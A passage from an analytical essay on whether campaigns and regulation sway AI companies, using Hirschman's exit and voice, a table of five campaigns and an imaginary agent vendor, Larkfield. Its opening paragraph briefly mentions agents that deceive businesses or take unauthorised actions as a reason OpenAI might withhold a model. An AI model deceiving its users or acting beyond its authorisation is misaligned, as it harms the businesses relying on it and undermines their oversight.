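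The law could have led to the same decision. Signatories to the EU's code must hold back models that exceed the risk limits they have set themselves, and the EU's enforcement powers had taken effect in August. OpenAI might also have withheld the model for commercial reasons, even without campaigners or regulators, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised.

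To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know when OpenAI set the standard that the model failed, whether it had released earlier models with similar results, and what its managers discussed before deciding. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That supports its explanation but doesn't show why it made the requirements stricter.

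The decision was not a change of course. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and continued to develop more capable agents.

### What do the successful campaigns have in common?

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", when dissatisfied people leave an organisation, and "voice", when they stay and complain. Complaints should carry more weight if the people making them can easily leave, especially for a competitor that already offers what they want. A specific demand should also help, because the company knows what would satisfy its critics. The cases with a clear outside demand fit this only partly:

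| Demand | Could protesters easily leave? | Did a rival already comply? | Cost of giving in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gaps on surveillance in OpenAI's contract | Yes | Yes, Anthropic | Low | Granted in three days |
| End Google's work on Maven | Yes, if their skills were in demand | Not needed, since many employers did no military work | Low | Granted within two months |
| Restore GPT-4o in August 2025 | Yes, but not with GPT-4o | No | Low, as the model still existed | Granted within days |
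| Keep GPT-4o after February 2026 | Yes, but not with GPT-4o | No | Continuing expense for few users | Refused |
| Keep the pledges to pause | Yes, but to developers making similar retreats | Not among the leading developers | Possibly enormous | Refused |

All five demands were specific, but some still failed. The GPT-4o campaign succeeded even though no competitor could supply what users wanted. The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how much the company had to give up, but it is easy to call a concession small after a company has made it. The table also can't show how often pressure works, because these are famous cases and many failed boycotts attract too little attention to be studied.

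Easy switching between chatbots probably helped most in the Pentagon dispute. Customers could cancel ChatGPT in minutes, and Anthropic had recently added a feature that let them import what another chatbot remembered about them. Claude's existence also made it harder for OpenAI to claim that its terms were the best an AI company could get, although Anthropic lost its government business for holding out for better terms.

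Campaigners could use the same approach against Larkfield, an imaginary company that sells an unattended office agent. They might ask it to make the agent get approval before spending money, and point customers to a competitor whose agent already does. Larkfield could make that change in its next update. Cancelling its unattended accounts department project would threaten much more of its future revenue, and campaigners might not find a competitor that had given up a similar project.

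Larkfield's customers would also find it harder to leave than people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday. To switch, a business that has handed its bookkeeping to an agent must move its records, reconnect its bank accounts and check that the replacement works. If it has dismissed its bookkeepers, it may have nobody left to check this. Customers find it harder to threaten to leave as they hand more work to autonomous agents.
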